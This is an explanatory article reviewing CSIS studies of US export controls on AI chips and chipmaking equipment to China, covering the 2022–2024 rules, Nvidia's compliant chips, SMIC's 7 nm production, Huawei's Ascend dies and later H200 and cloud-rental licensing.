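# CSIS on US chip export controls: the 2023 and 2024 rule updates and the gaps in enforcement

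## What do the US chip controls restrict, and how does CSIS study them?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and of the machines, software and parts that a factory needs to make such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes these export controls, decides on requests for permission to sell, and pursues violators. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has published a series of studies on how the controls work and where they have gaps. Gregory C. Allen, a former Defense Department official who headed the think tank's AI centre until 2025, wrote most of them.

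### Why chips became a security matter

AI developers train large models on thousands of chips that do simple arithmetic in parallel. In 2022 only a handful of firms could design processors good enough for the job, and China bought nearly all of its supply from one of them, the American company Nvidia. In CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, Allen cites an estimate that Nvidia made 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. Chinese experts had noticed the dependence too, writing "No chip, no AI" in a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Allen quoted that line to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*.

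The security argument for the controls depends on who in China ends up with the chips. China's government pursues "military-civil fusion", a policy meant to give the army access to the best commercial technology, and the US had struggled to sell chips to civilian buyers without the army getting them too. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to China's National University of Defense Technology, which builds supercomputers for the military. Direct sales ended, but shell companies kept buying the chips, and the university's later supercomputers still ran on them. Allen interprets the October 2022 rules as the US government's response to this failure. Since it could not keep chips from the army while allowing sales to everyone else, it would block sales to anyone in China, even an American company with a data centre there.

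US policy had also become more ambitious. For some 25 years, the US had let China's chip industry advance as long as it stayed a couple of generations behind. On 16 September 2022, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the US "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". In *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, Matthew Reynolds of CSIS's Economics Program treats that speech as the turning point.

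### What the October 2022 rules blocked

The controls came out in two parts. In early September 2022, news broke that the Commerce Department had told Nvidia and AMD to stop selling their best AI chips to China. Critics argued that this would help Chinese chip designers, who couldn't win customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and couldn't improve without customers. A ban on Nvidia's chips would give them those customers. Allen thought this reasoning was sound, but said the critics had seen only half the policy, and that the other half, published on 7 October, targeted China's ability to make replacement chips.

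The chip rules covered any processor that could both perform 300 trillion operations per second or more, by Allen's account, and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition was meant to exempt chips for games consoles and single computers while covering those that work together in data centres. The Biden administration planned to keep these thresholds fixed as the technology advanced. Allen told The Wire China in late 2023 that they matched the state of the art of about early 2020, so that China's disadvantage would start small and grow.

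The rest of the package dealt with Chinese substitutes. Chinese firms designed chips with American software, and sent the best designs to factories abroad that relied on American machines. The rules barred any factory in the world that used US technology from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers. They also cut off the equipment that factories in China could use to make such chips, and the American components that China could use to build that equipment itself.

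The rules also covered machines that China already owned. Advanced chipmaking tools need constant repair, spare parts and visits from the supplier's engineers, and the rules barred American firms and citizens from providing these to advanced Chinese factories, in the hope that existing production lines would decay. Allen described the controls as a whole as "strangling with an intent to kill". He saw one way out for China, which was to design chips domestically with pirated software and manufacture them domestically on older tools. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and phone company, took roughly that route within a year.

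Reynolds was more worried that the controls would hurt American toolmakers and help Chinese ones. China was the largest market for the big American toolmakers, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, which used their profits from ordinary machines to fund research on the next ones. Chinese factories had always preferred foreign tools to Chinese ones. He argued that if they lost access to foreign tools, their money would go to Chinese toolmakers, who might be weaker for years but would have the revenue to improve. This is the September objection applied one step up the supply chain, where the second half of the policy does not address it as easily.

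### How the rules stop a sale

The rules formally ban almost nothing, but they require a licence, meaning permission from BIS for a particular sale. A licence can be easy to get. BIS approved 113 licences, worth $61 billion, for suppliers to Huawei between November 2020 and April 2021, according to Reuters figures that Allen cites in CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. The requirement becomes a ban in practice when BIS applies a "presumption of denial", which means it will probably refuse unless the applicant makes a strong case that the sale would not harm national security, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2020) explains. From October 2022, a Chinese cloud company's order for top Nvidia chips was subject to that presumption.

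The controls differ in what sets off the licence requirement. Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, lay out the main types, and three of them matter most for the arguments over enforcement:

- The Entity List names organisations. Anyone who wants to ship controlled goods to a firm on it, such as the memory-chip maker YMTC, needs a licence.
- A country-wide control covers an item and a destination, whoever the buyer is. High-end AI chips for China fall under one.
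- An end-use control depends on purpose. A toolmaker may sell an etching machine to a Chinese factory for ordinary chips, but needs a licence if it knows that the machine will help to make advanced ones.

What an exporter needs to know depends on the type of control. For a country-wide control, the exporter only needs to know what the product is and where it is going. The Entity List works only as long as the buyer trades under its own name, and Allen noted in 2022 that Chinese organisations can swap shell companies in days or weeks. An end-use control requires the seller to know what happens inside somebody else's factory, where many of the same machines can make both permitted and forbidden chips. So the type of control that spares the most legitimate trade also leaves the most room for diversion, the passing of a legally sold item to a forbidden buyer or use.

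The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. Without it, China could buy the same goods from a factory in Taiwan or Malaysia, and the controls would achieve little. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, from manufacturing Huawei's designs, on the grounds that TSMC's factories used American machines. Allen and Goldston found that the Netherlands, Japan and others generally could restrict chips and chipmaking tools under their own laws, but often lacked equivalents of the foreign direct product rule and the Entity List. They concluded that missing legal powers could not alone explain why allies had failed to match the American rules, because willingness and enforcement staffing also mattered.

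### Nodes, light and yield

Many of the limits in the rules are based on "node", the name for a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are labelled in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced process. The October 2022 rules counted processors at 16 nm and below as advanced and set separate limits for memory chips.

To reach a smaller node, a factory has to draw finer lines. It draws them by lithography, which uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of a much shorter wavelength and draw finer features in one pass. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and it has never sold one to China. A factory without EUV can still reach 7 nm by building up each fine pattern from several coarser DUV exposures, but this is slower and less reliable.

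That cost shows up in the yield, the share of chips on a finished wafer that work. A factory pays for the whole wafer regardless of how many chips work. For 7 nm phone chips, Allen uses figures of $10,000 a wafer and 550 chips per wafer. If every chip worked, each would cost about $18. At a yield of 50 percent, the same wafer gives 275 good chips at about $36 each. A country can therefore "have" a node, meaning that its factories produce working chips, but be unable to make them at a price anyone would pay without a subsidy.

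### The controls in five dates

- May 2019: BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, at first to punish it for selling technology to Iran in violation of US sanctions.
- December 2020: BIS listed SMIC, China's most advanced maker of processors, but presumed denial only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below.
- October 2022: BIS issued the first China-wide controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment.
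- October 2023: BIS redrew the chip thresholds, which Nvidia had designed new products to slip under.
- December 2024: BIS added high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, along with more tools and 140 more organisations.

### Who wrote the CSIS studies, and on what evidence

Allen came to CSIS in April 2022 from the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He wrote his essay on the October 2022 rules before CSIS opened the centre he is known for, the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, in April 2023. Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, committed $5 million to it (CSIS, 2023). By March 2025 it was publishing under its present name, the Wadhwani AI Center. Aalok Mehta, who had worked on policy at OpenAI and Google, became its director in November 2025 (CSIS, 2025). Allen was by then a senior adviser, the title he gave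 the Senate that December. He announced his departure on the centre's podcast in April 2026, as CSIS's *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast* describes, and now runs his own firm, Decision Tree Research.

A second group worked on the trade side of CSIS. Emily Benson directed its Project on Trade and Technology and contributed to *Allied Perspectives on Semiconductor Export Controls* (2023), a set of essays that Allen edited. William Reinsch held the Scholl Chair in International Business, a programme that also included Benson. Barath Harithas, a senior fellow there until he too left, and Andreas Schumacher wrote *Where the Chips Fall*, a guide to the three rounds of rules and the gaps in each. CSIS itself takes no policy positions, so the recommendations in all these works are their authors' own.

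The authors generally read the regulations closely, often within days of publication, and compare them with customs figures, company statements, brokers' reports and press investigations. Readers can check these comparisons, and sometimes they need checking. In October 2022 Allen wrote that SMIC had reached mass production at 14 nm only that year, eight years after Intel. In his autumn 2023 study of Huawei, he wrote that SMIC's 14 nm factory was producing 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019, and cited the company's claim of capacity for 15,000 by the end of 2020. By those figures, the lag was closer to five years, and the industry that Washington set out to degrade was more advanced than the 2022 essay implied.

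Interviews are harder to weigh. The Huawei study repeatedly cites what "industry sources told CSIS", and some of its most important claims, including the estimate of SMIC's yield, rest only on such interviews. One source said that Japanese firms "have been gorging themselves on Chinese revenue". That may be true, but an employee of an American competitor would have good reason to say it, and the study does not identify the source's employer. Sources also contradict one another. One called the illegal diversion of parts and materials "rampant", while others said that rumours about the diversion of whole machines were entirely false. Allen rightly reported both claims and wrote that nobody had offered proof either way, but the reader still cannot tell which to believe.

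Government sources have a different weakness, since officials have a policy to defend, but the text of a rule can sometimes confirm what they say. In CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, officials told Allen that they meant to let China keep buying an old type of high-bandwidth memory under strict conditions, and the published threshold allows this.

The philanthropy Schmidt Futures paid for the October 2022 essay, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker concerned with humanity's long-term prospects, helped pay for the Huawei study. CSIS also takes donations from companies that the controls affect. CSIS's *Corporations*, an undated list of donors, puts the chip designer Qualcomm in the top band, at $250,000 or more. ASML, Samsung and SK Americas, an arm of the Korean group that owns the memory maker SK Hynix, each gave $100,000 to $249,999.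 Nvidia, the German chipmaker Infineon and the Semiconductor Industry Association each gave $50,000 to $99,999. CSIS's *Our Donors*, the disclosure for the year to September 2025, states that some of the support is tied to particular projects but does not match donors to studies.

Most of these companies lose sales when controls tighten, yet Allen has argued for tightening them. In 2023 he called for extending the controls to South Korea, home of Samsung and SK, and to Germany and ideally the whole European Union, home of Infineon and ASML. The donations probably didn't shape that conclusion, but they are one more reason to wonder which companies the unnamed industry sources worked for.

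## Why could Nvidia keep selling AI chips to China, and what did the October 2023 rules change?

The October 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing power and interconnect speed, the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia could therefore sell China a chip of any processing power as long as its interconnect was slow enough. It soon began selling one such chip there, the A800, followed by the much more powerful H800.

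Allen reconstructed the episode in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) from unnamed sources in government and industry. Officials had expected the rules to block Nvidia's best chip at the time, the A100, and its successor, the H100, leaving Chinese buyers with the V100 from 2017. They knew Nvidia might release a chip that exceeded only one of the two limits, but assumed this would take years, as new AI chips usually do.

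Nvidia kept selling AI chips to China by modifying its existing designs. Large chips often leave the factory with small defects, so designers include spare components and tiny electrical fuses. Blowing a fuse permanently switches off a faulty part while the rest of the chip still works. Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect without reducing their computing power, then sold them as A800s. The H800, a version of the H100, required light re-engineering.

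Slow links made training less efficient when thousands of chips worked on one model, because the chips had to keep exchanging results, but the loss was tolerable. Allen cites reporting that the two chips were so close to the originals that hardly anyone bothered to smuggle the originals in bulk. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the year to the end of October 2023, although that figure includes chips with little use in AI.

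Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it didn't change the thresholds until ten months later. The delay let Nvidia sell the H800 for nearly seven months before the US blocked it, according to *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP). The H800 therefore reached the market in spring 2023, when officials had already seen what Nvidia had done with the A800.

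### The three rules of October 2023

BIS announced three rules on 17 October 2023. Two CSIS papers from that year explain them: *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Emily Benson, and *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, by William Reinsch, Matthew Schleich and Thibault Denamiel.

The chip rule replaced interconnect speed with two other measures. Total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by bit length accounts for chips working faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's later H20 does 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit ones, so its TPP is 2,368 either way. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area, as defined by the rule, in square millimetres. BIS added this measure to stop buyers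 from getting the same power from a larger number of smaller chips.

The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), sorts data-centre chips into two tiers. A chip that meets the conditions in any row falls under control:

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
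| Lower | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Reinsch and his colleagues give 2.92 instead of 5.92 in the third row, which must be a misprint. Taken literally, 2.92 would exempt a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 3, which the actual rule controls.

The 4,800 figure is the old limit of 300 trillion operations per second multiplied by 16 bits. BIS had kept its limit on computing power and removed the second condition, which had let the A800 through. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and the A800 kept that speed, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The new rule therefore covered the A800, and it also covered the H800.

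Data-centre chips in the upper tier needed a licence for China, which BIS would presumably refuse. Sellers of lower-tier chips could use an exception if they notified BIS and waited 25 days to hear whether it objected. Both CSIS explainers describe a "gray zone" of chips outside the thresholds that sellers still had to report, but the rule itself applies the notification requirement to chips inside the tiers. Chips below all of the limits required neither a licence nor a notification, and Nvidia designed its next chips to stay below them.

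The same rule required a licence for exports to 43 more countries, by Benson's count, including Kyrgyzstan, whose chip trade had jumped for no obvious reason. BIS would usually approve these sales, so the requirement was mostly a way to monitor shipments. The rule also covered any company whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China, wherever the company itself was located. BIS had seen reports of Chinese firms buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, which a control based only on destination could not stop.

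The second rule added several dozen types of chipmaking equipment to the export controls, mainly for etching, cleaning and depositing layers on processors below 16 nm. It was meant to match the controls Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to, although the US went further than the Dutch on some DUV lithography machines. The third rule put 13 Chinese entities on the Entity List, including the AI chip designers Biren and Moore Threads. Factories outside China would need a licence to make chips for them.

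### Chips built to fit the new limits

Nvidia had three replacements ready within weeks. 3DTested's *Nvidia's latest regulation-compliant H20 GPU for China has been delayed* lists their figures, and each one stops just short of a different limit:

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it stays under |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | density of 3.2 |
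| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* gives the same 16-bit speeds, from a retailer's listings.

The H20 was a real step down for training, with a TPP about half the A800's and 15 percent of the H800's. But the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that one of the new chips, evidently the H20, beat the H100 by more than 20 percent at inference, which means running a finished model. When a language model writes text, the chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and it often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20's memory could move 4 terabytes per second, and the October 2023 thresholds didn't measure memory. BIS didn't restrict the sale of such memory to China until December 2024.

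This gap mattered more as inference took a larger share of AI computing. Allen cites a Barclays forecast that inference would make up 70 percent of it by 2026, and reports that Nvidia shipped a million H20s to China in 2024. Although the new rules weakened the chips that China could buy for training, Nvidia's revenue from Chinese customers rose to $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, almost twice its revenue there in the year it was selling the A800.

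### DeepSeek as evidence

In January 2025 the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on its earlier V3, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of its market value in a day. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on H800s for 2.788 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). Allen concluded that DeepSeek's success was in large part a delayed effect of the 2022 flaw, because the lab had bought its chips while they were legal and was still using them after BIS closed the gap. Many commentators instead took R1 as proof that the controls had failed.

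There is good evidence that DeepSeek used H800s. Allen reports the analyst Ben Thompson's point that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make sense mainly for chips with slow links. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", and elsewhere that Chinese firms needed two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Allen thinks the second remark describes the H800's handicap.

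But the claim that the flaw made V3 possible is weaker. The GPU-hours in DeepSeek's paper amount to 1,000 chips running for about four months. DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any of these controls existed. An H800 does about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100, and V3's training also used an 8-bit format that the A100 lacks. Even so, 10,000 A100s could probably have finished the run within three months. The paper's figure leaves out the many experiments before the final run, and the H800s and later chips gave DeepSeek more capacity for those.

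The later chips complicate Allen's reading too. He cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. If the estimate is right, only a fifth of these chips, the H800s, came through the 2022 gap. The H100s were contraband, and the H20s, the largest group, were legal under the October 2023 rules meant to close that gap.

The legal scholar Angela Zhang argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese labs to become efficient. Allen replied that every leading lab, American or Chinese, was already trying to do more with each chip and had strong financial reasons to. He said China's progress should instead be compared with how far it would have got with unlimited chips, and suggested that it might by then have been ahead. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what would have happened, so his suggestion is a guess.

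Published estimates of the gap range from about three to seven months. Allen (2025), in *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, put the lab's January 2025 models level with the best American ones of summer 2024, a lag of about half a year. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The research group Epoch AI found that models with downloadable weights lagged by six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American labs keep to themselves.

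In March 2025 Allen expected the controls to have their greatest effect in the years ahead, as American firms moved to newer chips and China stayed at 7 nm. The gap between released American and Chinese models has not widened yet. But Chinese labs never lost access to good chips, since they kept using H20s, smuggled chips and machines rented abroad, so this doesn't show that chips have stopped mattering.

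### Do the controls build up Nvidia's rivals?

Nvidia's main objection, which critics also raised in September 2022, is that the controls send its Chinese customers to its Chinese rivals. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association had warned in October 2023 that broad controls would push foreign customers to buy elsewhere.

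Allen replies first that Nvidia can sell every chip it gets. Its supply has fallen short of demand since 2022, so a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another buyer, usually an American company. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, described a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang to take their money. Allen's second reply is that Beijing wanted to replace Nvidia long before October 2022. It had ordered government agencies and many state-owned firms to drop foreign technology within three years, and Huawei had an AI chip ready for production at TSMC in 2020. American restrictions on Huawei stopped that plan, so Nvidia kept its Chinese customers.

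The supply argument is an answer only to the complaint about lost revenue. Selling chips outside China doesn't keep Chinese programmers on CUDA, the Nvidia software that ties developers to its hardware, and Allen regards CUDA as one of the company's greatest strengths. The argument about Beijing's intentions is better, and the events of 2025 and 2026 were close to a test of it.

### From the H20 to the H200

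The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 by requiring a licence, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume them (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). After a summit with Xi Jinping that year, Trump went much further by saying he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200.

The H200 uses the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. Its TPP is about 15,800. IFP calculates that this exceeds the export threshold almost tenfold, which is true of the lowest threshold, 1,600. It is a little over three times 4,800, the level at which a chip needs a licence whatever its density. By either measure, the H200 far exceeds what Nvidia could legally sell to China after October 2023.

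In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change official, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200 and weaker chips. The conditions, summarised in the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, partly address Allen's point about supply. The exporter has to show that the China orders don't take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users, and that their combined TPP is no more than half that of the chips it ships to American customers. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pushed staff to speed up approvals.

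Beijing turned out to be the obstacle to H200 exports. Kessler told Congress in July that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August China let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had an American licence for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

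Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of this generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had no plans to resume. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. If the quarter's revenue had covered all of those chips, they would have sold for $4,000 each, a fraction of their price, so Nvidia can't have booked most of them as sales to China in that quarter.

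All this counts against Huang's argument. Washington offered China the H200, a chip several times stronger than the H20, and Beijing rationed it to protect its own industry, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) had already concluded that the sales would help Chinese labs in the short term without slowing the push for domestic chips. Huang's defenders could answer that the offer came three years too late, after the controls had convinced Beijing that it could never rely on American suppliers, and the H200 episode doesn't rule that out.

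### Renting the chips instead

A Chinese company that can't import a chip can still use one in another country over the internet. Reinsch and his colleagues called this the missing piece of the October 2023 update. They cited iFlyTek, a blacklisted Chinese AI company that had rented access to A100s. BIS wrote in the rule that it was concerned about cloud services and asked the public how to respond, including whether cloud providers should have to check who their customers are.

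The headquarters rule stopped a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary from buying the chips, but it left this route open because a Malaysian or American company could still buy them and rent them out. The Trump administration then decided not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan for licensing chip exports worldwide, and this left exporters unsure whether the headquarters rule still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) explains that guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that it did. In that guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also assured legitimate data-centre operators that they didn't have to stop what they were doing. By then IST was describing the cloud as "a path of least resistance", and Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act to put some foreign rentals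 under export control law.

BIS acted before Congress did. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced AI chips going into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The licence covers the chips, which BIS already had the power to control, so the rule doesn't depend on whether renting out a computer is an export.

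Losing access to overseas data centres could seriously hurt some Chinese labs. Moonshot, whose model came within three months of the American ones, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all such access, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). But the licence requirement now depends on who rents the machines after the sale, and a data centre can change its customers far more easily than it can replace its chips.

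## How did SMIC make Huawei's 7 nm chips, and what did the December 2024 rules fix?

The October 2022 rules were meant to limit chip sales and push China's most advanced factories back to older technology. On 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7 nm processor that Huawei had designed and SMIC had made. The processor suggested that those factories were still advancing. Chinese state media declared that "extreme suppression by the US has failed".

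The phone was a comeback for Huawei. In late 2018, Huawei and Apple were the only companies selling phones with 7 nm processors, and TSMC made the chips for both. The US cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. By early 2023, Huawei hoped to sell only 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019, according to Allen's autumn 2023 study for CSIS. Huawei later raised the forecast to about 40 million, roughly half of them with the new chip.

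### How SMIC got to 7 nm

SMIC reached 7 nm before the October 2022 rules. It was selling simple 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining by July 2022, and possibly a year earlier. It had been working on N+2, the improved process it used for Huawei's phone, since at least early 2020. TSMC had already shown that a factory could mass-produce 7 nm chips with DUV machines alone.

The US had tried to keep SMIC from getting this far, but the wording of its 2020 Entity List entry was too narrow. The presumption of denial applied only to items "uniquely required" for making chips at 10 nm and below, and almost nothing except EUV machines fits that description. A tool that etches 14 nm wafers can usually etch 7 nm ones too. Industry sources told CSIS that factories can sometimes reuse more than 90 percent of their equipment between the two nodes. Exporters pointed this out in their licence applications,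 which BIS often approved. Reuters counted 188 licences for SMIC's suppliers, worth nearly $42 billion, in the six months to April 2021. Some tools that American companies built in Singapore or Malaysia needed no licence.

SMIC also bought equipment well before it needed it. It had been making 14 nm chips since 2019, so it already owned most of the equipment it needed for 7 nm, and it kept buying more while it could. After the October 2022 rules cut off American suppliers, Dutch and Japanese suppliers could keep selling for most of another year. Japan's controls took effect in late July 2023 and the Dutch controls in September, with a grace period until the end of the year for deliveries already licensed. China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data. Most came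 from the Netherlands and Japan.

The licence wording, approvals, customs figures and dates are documented, but the allegations of smuggling and deceit come from people Allen does not name. Some told him that SMIC used shell companies and partner firms to trick American exporters. SemiAnalysis claimed that SMIC was buying whole machines "for 28nm" and using them at 7 nm, citing only "rumors from China". Some of Allen's sources said this was entirely false, and that third parties, not American companies, were diverting the parts.

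Allen's March 2025 report for CSIS gives some support to SemiAnalysis's side. Sources told him that two Chinese chip firms, SiEn and Pensun, and a Huawei factory in Dongguan had transferred stockpiled American machines to SMIC's 7 nm factory in a deal completed in early 2025. SiEn and Pensun had assured the sellers that the machines would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. If the sources are right, whole machines did reach a forbidden factory, but more than a year after the Mate 60 came out. This evidence, too, comes from unnamed sources.

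SMIC probably bought most of what it needed for the phone legally. Allen thought this mattered because it would be harder to persuade allies to adopt tougher controls if SMIC had mostly bought its machines lawfully. But he thought SMIC had broken the foreign direct product rule by making the chip for Huawei. That rule forbids using American equipment to make Huawei's chips, no matter when the factory bought the equipment.

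### How many phone chips could SMIC make?

SMIC probably made far fewer 7 nm chips than the 231 million a year calculated in Allen's study. That figure assumes that its 7 nm factory processed 35,000 wafers a month, with 550 phone chips on each and no defects (35,000 × 550 × 12 = 231 million). Allen's industry sources put the yield at about 50 percent, and one said that the 35,000 wafers were the combined output of SMIC's 14 nm and 7 nm factories, with only about a third at 7 nm. Huawei expected to sell 60 million phones with these chips in 2024.

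| Assumption | Working phone chips a year |
|---|---|
| 35,000 wafers a month, every chip works | 231 million |
| Same wafers, 50 percent yield | 115.5 million |
| One-third of the wafers, 50 percent yield | 38.5 million |

The last figure is a sixth of the first and covers less than two-thirds of Huawei's 2024 target. SMIC was still expanding, so the autumn 2023 estimate of 38.5 million was not a ceiling. Poor yields would not necessarily have made Beijing give up, either. Allen calculated that at $10,000 a wafer, a subsidy of $4.2 billion a year would pay for all 35,000 wafers a month, a small sum compared with China's other spending on chips.

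### Huawei's AI chips and the TSMC dies

AI chips are much harder to make in quantity because they are so large. Huawei's main one in 2025, the Ascend 910B, had a die (the piece of silicon cut from the wafer) of 666 square millimetres. In his March 2025 report, Allen estimated that about 80 fit on a wafer, and a source told him that only 20 percent, or 16, worked fully. SMIC's yield on phone chips was 50 to 70 percent by then.

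These yields are roughly compatible. Defects land at random, and an Ascend die is at least five times the area of a phone chip, so it is free of defects about as often as five neighbouring phone chips all are. At a phone-chip yield of 70 percent, the expected Ascend yield is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17 percent. At 50 percent, it is 3 percent, so the Ascend figure fits the top of Allen's range much better than the bottom. The Financial Times had reported an Ascend yield of about 40 percent. Allen's sources denied this, and he suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted chips that worked with reduced performance.

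SMIC was processing about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. If it had made only Ascend chips, it would have produced 320,000 good dies a month. Government officials told Allen that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Huawei had ordered them through shell companies, and TSMC shipped them to China in violation of US controls. SMIC would have needed more than six months of its entire 7 nm output to make that many.

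Huawei combines two of these dies with high-bandwidth memory to make its more powerful Ascend 910C. Two million dies are enough for a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 if, as industry sources told Allen, a quarter fail during assembly. DeepSeek reportedly found that the 910C had about 60 percent of the performance of an Nvidia H100 when running trained models, and was unattractive for training. In November 2024, the US ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips to China. In January 2025, it added the Foundry Rule, which in effect limits advanced chip production to approved customers.

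With the machines from SiEn, Pensun and Dongguan, SMIC hoped to reach 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nm by the end of 2025. If all of those wafers were used for Huawei's Ascend chips, they would yield 800,000 good dies a month, enough for 400,000 Ascend 910Cs before assembly losses. Allen thought it unlikely that they would all go to Ascends, because Huawei also needed 7 nm chips for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment.

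How much the controls had held SMIC back depends on what it would have produced without them, and Allen's reports give different figures for that. In his December 2024 report for CSIS, he wrote that SMIC had once expected to process "hundreds of thousands" of 7 nm wafers a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. Allen gives no source for that larger figure. His 2023 study gives a target of 35,000, from a Chinese broker's 2020 report, and his March 2025 report gives a combined maximum of 85,000 for SMIC's two advanced factories. If the target was 35,000, an output of 20,000 is a shortfall of less than half, which is much weaker evidence that the controls worked than a shortfall from hundreds of thousands.

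### What the December 2024 rules changed

BIS published its next large package of rules on 2 December 2024. Much of it targeted the gaps that had let SMIC advance, but its biggest addition was a limit on high-bandwidth memory, which one analyst estimates makes up half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

Memory needs a licence for sale to China, or to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere, if its bandwidth in gigabytes per second divided by its area in square millimetres is above 3.3. BIS will presumably refuse. The rule blocks every type later than HBM2, which dates from 2016, and allows HBM2 only if the seller deals directly with the final user and the memory doesn't go into AI chips. Only three companies matter in this market: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the US. The rule covers the Korean companies because they make their memory with American machines.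 Memory already fixed to a processor was exempt, so Nvidia could still sell the H20.

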